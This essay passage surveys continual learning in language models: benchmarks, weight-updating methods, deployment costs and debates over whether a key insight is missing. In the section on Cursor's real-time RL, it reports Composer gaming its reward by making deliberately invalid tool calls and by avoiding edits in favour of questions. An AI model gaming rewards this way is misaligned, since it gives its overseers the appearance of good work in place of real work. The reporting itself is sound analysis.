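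### How to measure learning from experience

A high score on a sequence of tasks may only mean that the model was already good at them. To measure learning, a benchmark needs tasks where earlier work helps with later work, and a way to subtract what the model could do without that earlier work.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence. In a compositional stream, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones. An agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it for a program that sorts invoices. A naive stream doesn't guarantee this reuse. The researchers found that naive streams barely distinguish good memory designs from bad ones, while compositional streams show more clearly which designs help an agent learn new things. On naive streams and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little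 and sometimes made the agent worse.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds each sequence around a hidden structure that the model cannot know from its training. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it doesn't use. An agent that remembers what the columns mean needs fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so the agent also has to discard outdated knowledge.

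The benchmark runs every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each question. The gain on a question is the first reward minus the second. Suppose there are only four questions:

| Question | Queries, fresh start | Queries, with experience | Reward, fresh start | Reward, with experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
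| 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 10.5 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

To compare domains with different kinds of reward, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

normalised gain = (R_experience − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

If the maximum reward is 1, this gives 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent. A more capable system that averaged 0.6 both times would have a higher reward but a gain of zero. The division also favours systems that start near the maximum. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as a 50 percent gain, although it is half as large as the rise in the example.

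### What the best systems score

Asawa and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 with several kinds of memory. With "full history", the model keeps the whole record of earlier problems in its context window. With a notepad, it keeps its own notes. Mem0 is a program that extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. The table shows some of their results, with the cost of running a system through one task sequence.

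| Memory | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
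| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |

Even the best system made only a quarter of the improvement available to it. The results partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Full history beat ACE and the notepads, but Mem0 did as well as full history with the same model. The top two systems' scores are too close to rank, and the two systems are tied at 0.241 on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which apparently averages the gains without dividing by the room for improvement.

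ACE's poor result doesn't contradict the AppWorld experiments. ACE was better than having no memory in both studies, but here it lost to an agent that keeps the full record of its own attempts, a comparison Zhang and colleagues did not make. The full record also has an advantage on this benchmark because the sequences contain only tens of problems, whereas the record of a year of work would not fit in the model's context.

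The average combines very different results across domains. The best system clearly improved at predicting sales and mapping which radio channels are in use, but learned very little about playing poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or forecasting disease outbreaks. The outbreak experts who checked the forecasting tasks thought there was something to learn, but the models seem to have followed misleading correlations. In the database task, much of the gain arose because runs that started fresh often scored zero, and less of it came from steady improvement with experience.

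Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an even worse result in a test closer to learning a skill. Models played part of a cooperative card game, Earthborne Rangers, 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook and encouragement to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so 30 should be enough to show some progress. Newer models may do better, but Epoch AI has stopped publishing its charts of learning across playthroughs.

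Other results are more encouraging. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, in order of difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally helped, though by very different amounts depending on the model and domain. In ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents worked in 134 realistic environments for 12 hours, and their average score at time t closely followed the curve

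S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted ceiling S_max is 55 percent, and the time to reach half of it, t_mid, is 0.8 hours. With β at 0.93, the curve reaches about 51 percent after 12 hours, so more time would add little. The curve tracks progress within one long task, so it does not show that the agent would start the next task any better. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not show this either, because, as Asawa and colleagues note, the benchmark measures skills acquired within a single environment.

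### Do the weights have to change?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel sets out the case for fixed weights before arguing against it. The argument is that models learn very inefficiently during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and models keep getting better at this. New employees often need six months to become productive. If those six months of work fitted in the context window, a model could learn the job without changing its weights. Amodei had made a similar argument about a window of 100 million words.

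Patel replies first that learning within a session may not improve as broadly as this assumes. Reinforcement learning works best where a model can repeat the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, which is possible in programming but not with a court case or an election. Developers hope that practice on repeatable tasks will produce a general ability to learn. Patel doubts it, partly because Amodei told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, though Patel admits he could be reading too much into the remark.

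He then makes three arguments against relying on stored context. First, he says a record that grows with every user and every day is "just not scalable". Second, people compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalise, whereas a model's context is more like a savant's memory for random numbers. Third, keeping the weights fixed wastes what the model could learn from deployment. He estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users. None of that work improves the model, even though it is where the model is used in real organisations and makes real mistakes.

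The argument about scale holds for raw transcripts but is weaker for notes. Zou's agent discarded more than 90 percent of what it had read and still answered three quarters of the questions. One user's notes could stay manageable for a long time, but the lessons from millions of users could not all fit in one context window. Software would have to search for the relevant ones, and the model could not use any that the search missed.

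The evidence on compression is mixed. Language models seem to be bad at compressing experience into text. In ACE, detailed notes worked better than short ones, and in the Continual Learning Bench results, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with notepads than with the full history. But compressing experience into weights has problems too. TTT-E2E lost nearly every passkey outside its attention window, and SEAL began forgetting within eight passages. The best support for Patel comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, in which a model practised with expert answers in its context and afterwards did better on new questions without them.

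His point about waste seems the strongest. Notes about one company's work make the model better for that company and nobody else. Still, a developer could save transcripts and train the next version on them, which doesn't require a model that learns continuously. Customers would have to agree, and somebody would have to work out which decisions had turned out well, perhaps months later. The waste is a reason to get experience into the weights eventually, but the weights could stay fixed between versions.

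These results do not show whether changing the weights would fix the failures seen in the benchmarks. The models Epoch AI tested may have failed to improve because notes cannot hold the skill of playing well. They may equally have failed to work out which decisions lost them points, in which case training on the same 30 playthroughs might not have helped either. The second explanation would fit Sutskever's view that the deeper problem is poor generalisation.

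A fair comparison between systems that update their weights and systems that keep them fixed would give both the same experience. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) compared them this way in *CLaaS* and found that updating the weights helped more with later tasks than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. Their result comes from a single adversarial task. Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa and colleagues, would allow a much broader comparison, but they did not test any method that changes the weights.

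## How the cases compare, and what has reached deployed models

The table compares the main methods described so far. "Largest model" means the largest in any published test, and "longest sequence" means the most things one model has learned one after another. A dash means no example is known.

| Method | What changes | Outlasts the session | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence | Tests by other groups | In a released model |
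|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-rule layers | a small matrix in each layer | no | 2.8 trillion | one text | several | yes |
| TTT layers | a small model in each layer | no | 1.3 billion | one text | as a baseline | – |
| Titans | a memory network | no | 1.3 billion | one text | one small rebuild | – |
| Hope | memory and feed-forward blocks | only if saved | 8 billion | 2 languages | – | – |
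| Sleep phase | new experts in slower blocks | yes | 8 billion | 2 languages | – | – |
| TTT-E2E | some feed-forward blocks | no | 3 billion | one text | – | – |
| In-Place TTT | part of the feed-forward blocks | no | 14 billion | one text | one, less favourable | – |
| ARC adapters | an adapter | no | 8 billion | one puzzle | several similar methods | – |
| SEAL | an adapter | yes | 7 billion | 8 passages | as a baseline | – |
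| TTT-Discover | an adapter | no | 120 billion | one problem | – | – |
| Self-distillation | all weights | yes | 14 billion | 3 skills | two similar papers | – |
| Sparse memory | a few memory slots | yes | 1.3 billion | 1,824 chunks of text | one follow-up | – |
| Self-generated replay | all weights | yes | 1 billion | 4 toy tasks | – | – |
| CRAFT | small add-ons | yes | 7 billion | 15 tasks | – | – |
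| Text notes | text files | yes | frontier models | tens of problems | several | yes |

Only two of the fifteen methods are in wide use, and neither makes lasting changes to a model's weights. Delta-rule layers discard their weight changes before each new text, and text notes persist without changing the weights. The methods that do make lasting changes have no published tests on models with more than 14 billion weights, and the largest model in the table has 200 times as many.

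### Few groups and few shared tests

Nine of the fifteen methods come from three clusters of researchers, so there have been fewer independent attempts than papers. Ali Behrouz co-wrote the papers on Titans, Hope and the sleep phase, as well as those on Miras, ATLAS, TNT and Titan-Llama. Yu Sun helped lead the work on TTT layers, TTT-E2E and TTT-Discover. The papers on ARC adapters, SEAL and self-distillation also share authors.

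Some results, including those for Titans and In-Place TTT, have looked weaker when other people repeated the experiments. SEAL held up better, since the Google group measured almost the same score on single passages as the SEAL paper reported.

The most widely shared tests hide an item in a long text and measure memory within a session. For lasting learning, the only test two of these clusters share is SEAL's set of Wikipedia questions. Nobody can tell from the published numbers, for example, whether self-distillation causes less forgetting than sparse memory, because self-distillation was used to teach three skills and sparse memory to teach a thousand trivia facts.

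### Delta-rule layers in open models

Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in 75 percent of the layers of its 2025 model Qwen3-Next because it needs much less memory and computing time than attention, according to heise online's *Alibaba's LLM Qwen3 at the next level*. Alibaba kept the mix of the two from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Qwen4, with 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers. Only those 12 layers store keys and values that accumulate as the text gets longer, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

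Saving money was the main purpose, but quality improved too. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares three models with 25 billion weights, each trained on 480 billion tokens. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 percent on nine benchmarks. A model with full attention in every fourth layer and a 128-token window in the rest averaged 51.2, and one with Gated DeltaNet in place of the windows averaged 53.8. The Qwen Team cautions that this comparison does not isolate the cause of each improvement. The benchmarks consist of fairly short questions on subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so they are a weak test of recall from long texts. The Qwen Team relies on the remaining attention layers for such recall, because it thinks no fixed-size memory can reproduce direct lookup exactly.

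Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has its own version of the layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) presented it as a drop-in replacement for full attention. Songlin Yang, the first author of Gated DeltaNet, is also a co-author of this paper, so the two efforts were not wholly separate. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its whole state by a single forgetting rate α, while KDA has a separate rate for each row. If the state is (2, 3), an α of 0.5 turns it into (1, 1.5), but KDA can apply rates of 1 and 0.5 to get (2, 1.5), which keeps the first entry and fades the second.

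According to the survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Moonshot's researchers settled on three KDA layers for every layer of full attention, which they considered the best balance between efficiency and accuracy. Moonshot has since used nearly the same ratio in Kimi K3, a far larger model whose weights it scheduled for release in July 2026. K3's model card lists 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, 69 of them KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on another developer's model, reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in models of 5 to 15 billion weights.

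Other developers use different methods to make attention more efficient. *HySparse* (2026) lists Nemotron and Jamba as models that use Mamba layers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3 as models that use sliding windows. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) mentions Ring-2.5-1T, which has seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

Some of the strongest open models now rely mainly on fast weights to use earlier context, though only within a single session.

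### Learning from live users

The nearest thing to lasting learning from deployment is at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. In March 2026 it described how it trains Composer, its coding model, on the way people react to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
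2. It adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to look for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

Working this fast keeps the training on-policy, or nearly so. The main attraction is that the users are real, because the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than a computer for the model to practise on.

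Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the trained version, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Cursor was evaluating its own product. Jackson and colleagues, who reported the results for Cursor, give no margins of error and don't say how many updates produced the gains.

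Composer also learned behavior that nobody wanted. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

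This is continual learning in the sense that experience in use permanently changes the weights. It closely resembles the crude early version that a co-author of AI 2027 had described to Patel, except that Cursor's rounds of training can come several times a day. But every user gets the same new version. The reward signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress, so one programmer's explanation of a house style will hardly affect the next release. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Jackson and colleagues check each version for regressions but don't otherwise measure what the model forgets over many updates.

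Cursor does not build its models entirely from scratch, either. Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor.

### What the frontier laboratories have announced

As of September 2026, no frontier laboratory seems to have announced a model whose weights keep learning from its users. This does not cover the last three months of the year. Google's October post about the sleep phase describes only research.

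Google is the obvious candidate because it produced Titans and Hope. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, December 2025) promoted Titans to a general audience as the start of a new generation of models, but did not mention Gemini, Google's main family of models. The month before, Behrouz and Mirrokni had introduced Hope as a proof-of-concept variant of Titans. Google does not appear to have said publicly that any Gemini model uses either one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and gave continual learning and better memory as examples, which suggests he does not think Titans has already supplied them.

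The researchers closest to the work have also been cautious. Transformer reported that when an investor asked Behrouz how far nested learning had come towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication that nested learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

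### Did continual learning get solved in 2026?

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He did not define "satisfying", so the forecast is hard to score exactly, but the public record does not support it so far.

Researchers still described continual learning as an open problem well into 2026. In May, Lampinen (2026) described a growing sense that it was one of the widest gaps between people and AI, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* On 11 September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge's default explanation was that models never learn to generalise well and continual learning stays unsolved, although he thought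 this unlikely.

The poor results on Continual Learning Bench and in Epoch AI's card game suggest the same conclusion, though both tests used models from before the autumn.

Douglas's forecast looks better if good notes count as a solution. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that models will steadily get better at using written memories, which would make "prosaic" continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. Zou's agent, which applied about half of what it had picked up from passing remarks, is some evidence for this. But using only half of such hints would be unimpressive for a person after ten days on the job, and getting better at the work itself is the harder problem.

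### Why providers keep the weights shared

Even a method that worked well would be awkward to deploy. A chip that runs a language model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If 100 people share a model, the chip can fetch a set of weights once and apply it to all 100 conversations. If each person has a different model, it has to fetch 100 sets. Separate models would also need far more storage. K3 uses about four bits per weight, so one copy takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and copies for a million users would take up roughly 1.4 million terabytes.

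Adapters avoid most of this cost because users share the main model, and each user's adapter is only about the size of a short phone video, by Transformer's estimate. But an adapter only works with the model it was trained on. When the provider moves to a new model, that model can read the old notes, but the provider has to train every adapter again, which requires keeping the data each one learned from.

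Personal weights would also interfere with caching, the reuse of saved calculations for text that comes up again. Two users with different weights would generally get different calculations for the same document, so they could not share a saved copy. Kimi says that over 90 percent of the input to K3 in coding work comes from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price.

Delta-rule layers already cause a milder version of this problem. With attention, a provider can reuse the keys and values of any opening that two texts share, but it can reuse a delta-rule layer's state only if it saved that state at the right point. Moonshot had to develop new caching software before it could serve K3 cheaply.

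Safety testing is the other main barrier. Developers normally test a model and then release that same model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model. Cursor can test every release because it has one shared version, but a provider with a million personal versions would have to test them all or show that no user's data could push a model outside safe limits. Composer's broken tool requests are a fairly harmless example of what can go wrong. A personal model could learn a similar trick from one user's feedback, and far fewer people would be able to notice.

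Tracing the fault would also be hard. Bing Liu told Transformer that when several learning systems run side by side, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

### What unpublished work could hide

The developers of the strongest closed models do not publish detailed designs. Some of these models may already contain delta-rule layers or something like a Titans memory, and an outsider could not easily tell from their answers. Patel chose his guests for the September discussion partly because they worked at relatively open companies and could speak on the record.

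A large laboratory may also have tried self-distillation or the sleep phase on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. It would have reason not to publish either way, since a success would help competitors and few companies publicise their failures. The models in the table may therefore be small more because academics cannot afford larger ones and companies are unwilling to publish their results than because the methods stop working at larger sizes.

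A product that learned from each user would be much harder to hide, because people would notice it getting better at their work and the company would want to advertise it. The lack of an announcement is therefore reasonable evidence that no such product is on sale, but weak evidence about what laboratories use internally. A company might hold back a working method for some time while it dealt with costs and safety tests. If the evidence Amodei alluded to in July 2025 was a method that already worked, then by September 2026 Anthropic had gone more than a year without selling it, despite strong commercial reasons to release even a rough version early.

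## Whether a steady stream of papers is evidence against one missing insight

The best argument that continual learning is arriving in small steps is the order in which the papers appeared. Each new delta-rule layer, from DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet to Moonshot's version of it, corrected a weakness in the one before. Work on lasting changes to the weights followed a similar pattern. Self-distillation did not need the reward that reinforcement learning requires, and the sleep phase was a response to forgetting in Hope. If each paper fixes a fault in earlier work, the number of remaining faults should be falling.

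But nobody knows how long the list of faults is, and some repairs have brought old ones back. TTT-E2E dropped key-value memories to predict text better but could not find passkeys outside its attention window, and In-Place TTT went back to plain addition. Many of the repairs also concern memory within one session, so even completing them all would not help a model remember last month's work.

### How far the papers should move anyone

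Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that a piece of evidence E justifies. For the granular view and the single-insight view, its odds form is

odds after = odds before × P(E | granular) / P(E | single insight)

P(E | granular) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the granular view is right. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If both views make the evidence almost equally likely, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, however impressive the evidence looks.

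The probabilities in this table are illustrative. The last column gives the probability of the granular view for someone who began at 50 percent.

| Evidence | P(E \| granular) | P(E \| single insight) | Likelihood ratio | Granular view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steady stream of papers, each with a repair | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Steady gains on one shared test as models get larger | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
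| No steady gains on that test, though several groups tried | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 32% |

Someone who accepts Hanson's argument that most innovation comes in small pieces might instead start out 70 percent confident in the small-steps view. The stream of papers would raise that to 73 percent, and steady gains on a shared test would raise it to 90 percent.

The result depends most on the 0.8 probability of seeing a steady stream of papers if one insight is missing. A critic could argue that this is too high, because researchers who lack a decisive idea tend to get stuck and turn to other subjects. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of the small-steps view from 54 to 66 percent.

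A steady stream of papers is likely even if one insight is missing. Researchers publish whether or not they are near the goal. A paper normally has to improve on an earlier one in some respect, but researchers choose which fault to work on, naturally pick one they think they can repair, and usually choose the tests as well. Long documents are expensive to process, so companies would pay for better memory layers even if nobody cared about lasting learning. And if a decisive idea is missing, people working in a productive line of research can't see that from inside it. The number of papers therefore mostly reflects how many people are working on the problem.

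Counting each paper separately would also overstate the evidence, because nine of the fifteen methods compared earlier come from three clusters of researchers. Once Titans had attracted attention, the same group was likely to publish more papers whichever view was correct, so those papers add almost no evidence. Ten papers with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each would raise a probability of 50 percent to 85 percent only if they were independent.

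A shared test is more informative because researchers cannot choose it to suit their own method. Testing on larger models matters because several gains have shrunk or vanished outside the original experiments. If one insight is missing, scores on a good test of lasting learning should stay low until someone finds it. The illustrative probability of 0.15 is above zero because models sometimes find another way to pass a test, as they did with ARC.

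No published experiment yet provides this evidence. Continual Learning Bench could serve as the shared test, but only once researchers use it on methods that change a model's weights. Until then, the lack of steady gains on that benchmark isn't evidence against the view that progress comes in small steps either.

### Attention before the Transformer

The history of attention is a rough check on whether small papers can precede a large step. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, which let it look back at particular words of the original sentence as it wrote each word of the translation. In 2015, Luong, Pham and Manning compared simpler ways of scoring the relevance of each original word. In 2016, Parikh and colleagues used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced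 the Transformer, a translation network without recurrence.

The Transformer appeared in 2017 after three years of modest improvements, much like the recent work on memory. Those improvements therefore didn't show that no large step was coming. The small papers had also brought that step closer, because the Transformer took its central operation, attention, from them.

The Transformer was a larger step than it first appeared. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented it to beat the best translation systems, and that it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

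This is a single case, and people remember it because of how it ended. Many other lines of small papers have led to nothing larger. The precedent makes it reasonable to think that a steady stream of papers is very likely even if one insight is missing, but it does not show that a similar advance is coming for memory.

### How much progress came from few changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the same transition in a wider study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given quality of language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and they investigated which algorithms were responsible.

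In one study, researchers removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements, such as newer ways of encoding word positions, had reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. The researchers also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7 times less. Small improvements evidently overlap, so combining the gains claimed in separate papers can exaggerate their total effect.

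A factor of 7.9 is still far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the difference by training both kinds of network at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, reaching a factor of 29 when the networks had to predict more accurately. They then extrapolated these trends to 2023 computing budgets.

| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of the total |
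|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes combined | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The reductions multiply to about 3,360, so each share is a ratio of logarithms. The Transformer's share, for example, is log 352 / log 3,360, or 0.72. The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from better data, errors in their extrapolation or many small innovations they did not test.

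The researchers conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. This is the best quantitative support for the single-insight view, but it depends on a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million weights. The two biggest changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25 percent in either direction, but they admit that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

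The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out experiments on training data. Patel says he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement, mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Most of that looks like incremental work. The two results are compatible, since the Transformer already existed in 2019. Together they suggest one large change in architecture followed by years of smaller improvements, mostly in data.

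For research on memory, the dependence on scale matters more than the exact shares. An idea whose advantage grows with computation can look ordinary in a small model, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognise such ideas until they spend a lot on computing. No method that makes lasting weight changes has a published test above 14 billion weights, so a decisive idea could already be in print. An advantage can also shrink with scale, as TTT-E2E's lead over full attention did before mostly levelling off.

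One large idea can also produce a smooth record of results. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with them, so measured progress would have continued every year even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. Christiano's expectation of gradual change is mainly about results, while Byrnes's belief in a decisive idea is about their cause, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

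The choice of baseline can also create an appearance of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a refinement that doubles efficiency. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at double when measured against Transformers without the refinement. Similarly, in memory research, Hope clearly improves on Titans at finding hidden items, but both are far behind an ordinary Transformer on the harder versions of that test.

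### Increments that add up

The granular view could be right even if no single method is sufficient. Self-distillation, sparse memory and self-generated replay address different parts of the problem, and a developer could combine them and release frequent updates, as Cursor already does. The methods might achieve a great deal together even if each achieves little alone, as happened with the improvements behind the first atomic bomb. Amodei's example of reasoning also suggests that an obstacle can look more fundamental than it is.

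Partial success would also be useful. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that stored memories and adapters would bring radical change, but thought they could teach a model the kind of preferences Patel had complained about. These could include the host's dislike of long introductions, though probably not the editor's growing skill at choosing clips.

Most of these methods reduce forgetting but do little to make a model learn faster, which weakens this case. They still need an expert's answer, a reward or many rewordings of each fact. A model that forgot nothing would still learn too slowly if it needed a thousand examples of a good clip. The small-steps view also requires learning to become more efficient, and the published work offers much less evidence of steady progress there.

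### An idea that nobody has had

Byrnes's view explains this weakness. If the human cortex runs one learning algorithm that fits in a small genome, a better method than today's must exist. Almost every weight-updating method described so far uses gradient descent towards a target its designers chose, such as the next token, a stored value or a test score. A person opening a restaurant gets better at it even though most of their decisions have no such target.

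The failures on tests of learning fit this account. The models that never improved at Epoch AI's card game knew a great deal and reasoned well, so they may have lacked the ability to learn from experience.

But the argument from the brain shows only that a better learner is possible. That learner could consist of dozens of separate mechanisms, each described in its own small paper. The short genome does not rule this out, because a short computer program can contain many distinct tricks. The argument also does not show that AI has to work the same way as the brain. The view that one insight is missing is hard to test before someone finds the insight, because it is compatible with almost any amount of progress on other problems.

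### Too few examples of anyone learning

Perhaps the designs are good enough but the training data are not. Titans, Hope and TTT-E2E all use ordinary text, such as web pages and books, to learn how to update themselves. A book shows the finished product and rarely records a person trying something, hearing what was wrong and doing better the next week. A memory trained on books will learn to keep whatever helps predict the rest of a book, but this training will do little to teach it to learn from criticism.

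Earlier experiments give this idea some support. In both Schmidhuber's parking task and SEAL, systems learned better when their training included practice at learning. Patel and Han's finding that data explains most of the recent progress also gives the idea some support.

Developers could collect long records of people learning jobs, or build simulated jobs in which later rewards depend on earlier lessons. They could also design a model that tends to learn from feedback without much practice. All of these would be expensive or difficult. Zou's simulated user produced 130,000 tokens a day. At that rate, 125 workdays would produce about 16 million tokens, and TTT-E2E would have to update its weights 16,000 times to process them. Its designers trained it on texts that required at most 128 updates. Simulated jobs also need rewards that a model can't cheat, and even Cursor, with real users, had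 trouble preventing cheating.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between an existing memory design trained on such records and the same design trained on books. If training on the records worked better, the improvement might be sudden and look like the result of a decisive insight, even though the architecture would be old.

### Nothing important is missing

The remaining possibility is that models can keep becoming more capable without lasting weight changes. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published what may be the best evidence for this. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

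METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but was not confident about this.

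The finding has several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

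METR does not mention continual learning in its headline conclusions, so linking the two is an inference. No frontier laboratory had announced a model whose weights keep learning from its users, yet progress apparently sped up anyway. The learning may happen between versions, while text notes cover what a particular customer needs in the meantime. If so, lasting memory inside a single model is a convenience, and its absence has not held anyone back much.

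The evidence against one missing insight is weakest for messy tasks, where it is most needed. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Fixed weights should do the least harm in programming and mathematics, because a model can check its work there. Someone who thinks a decisive idea is missing could also have expected rapid progress in those subjects, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether a model could learn to be a good video editor.

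METR published a second post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

### What Patel and Christiano said in November 2026

Patel still thinks something is missing. On 24 November, he said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

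He reconciles these by arguing that AI research is unusually easy to check. For instance, researchers can measure progress precisely by a model's error on text it has not seen before, or by the time it takes to master an unfamiliar video game. AI systems could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs. Patel imagines them making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would produce systems as generally capable as people. If he is right, the missing ability may delay superintelligence only until automated researchers work out how to add it.

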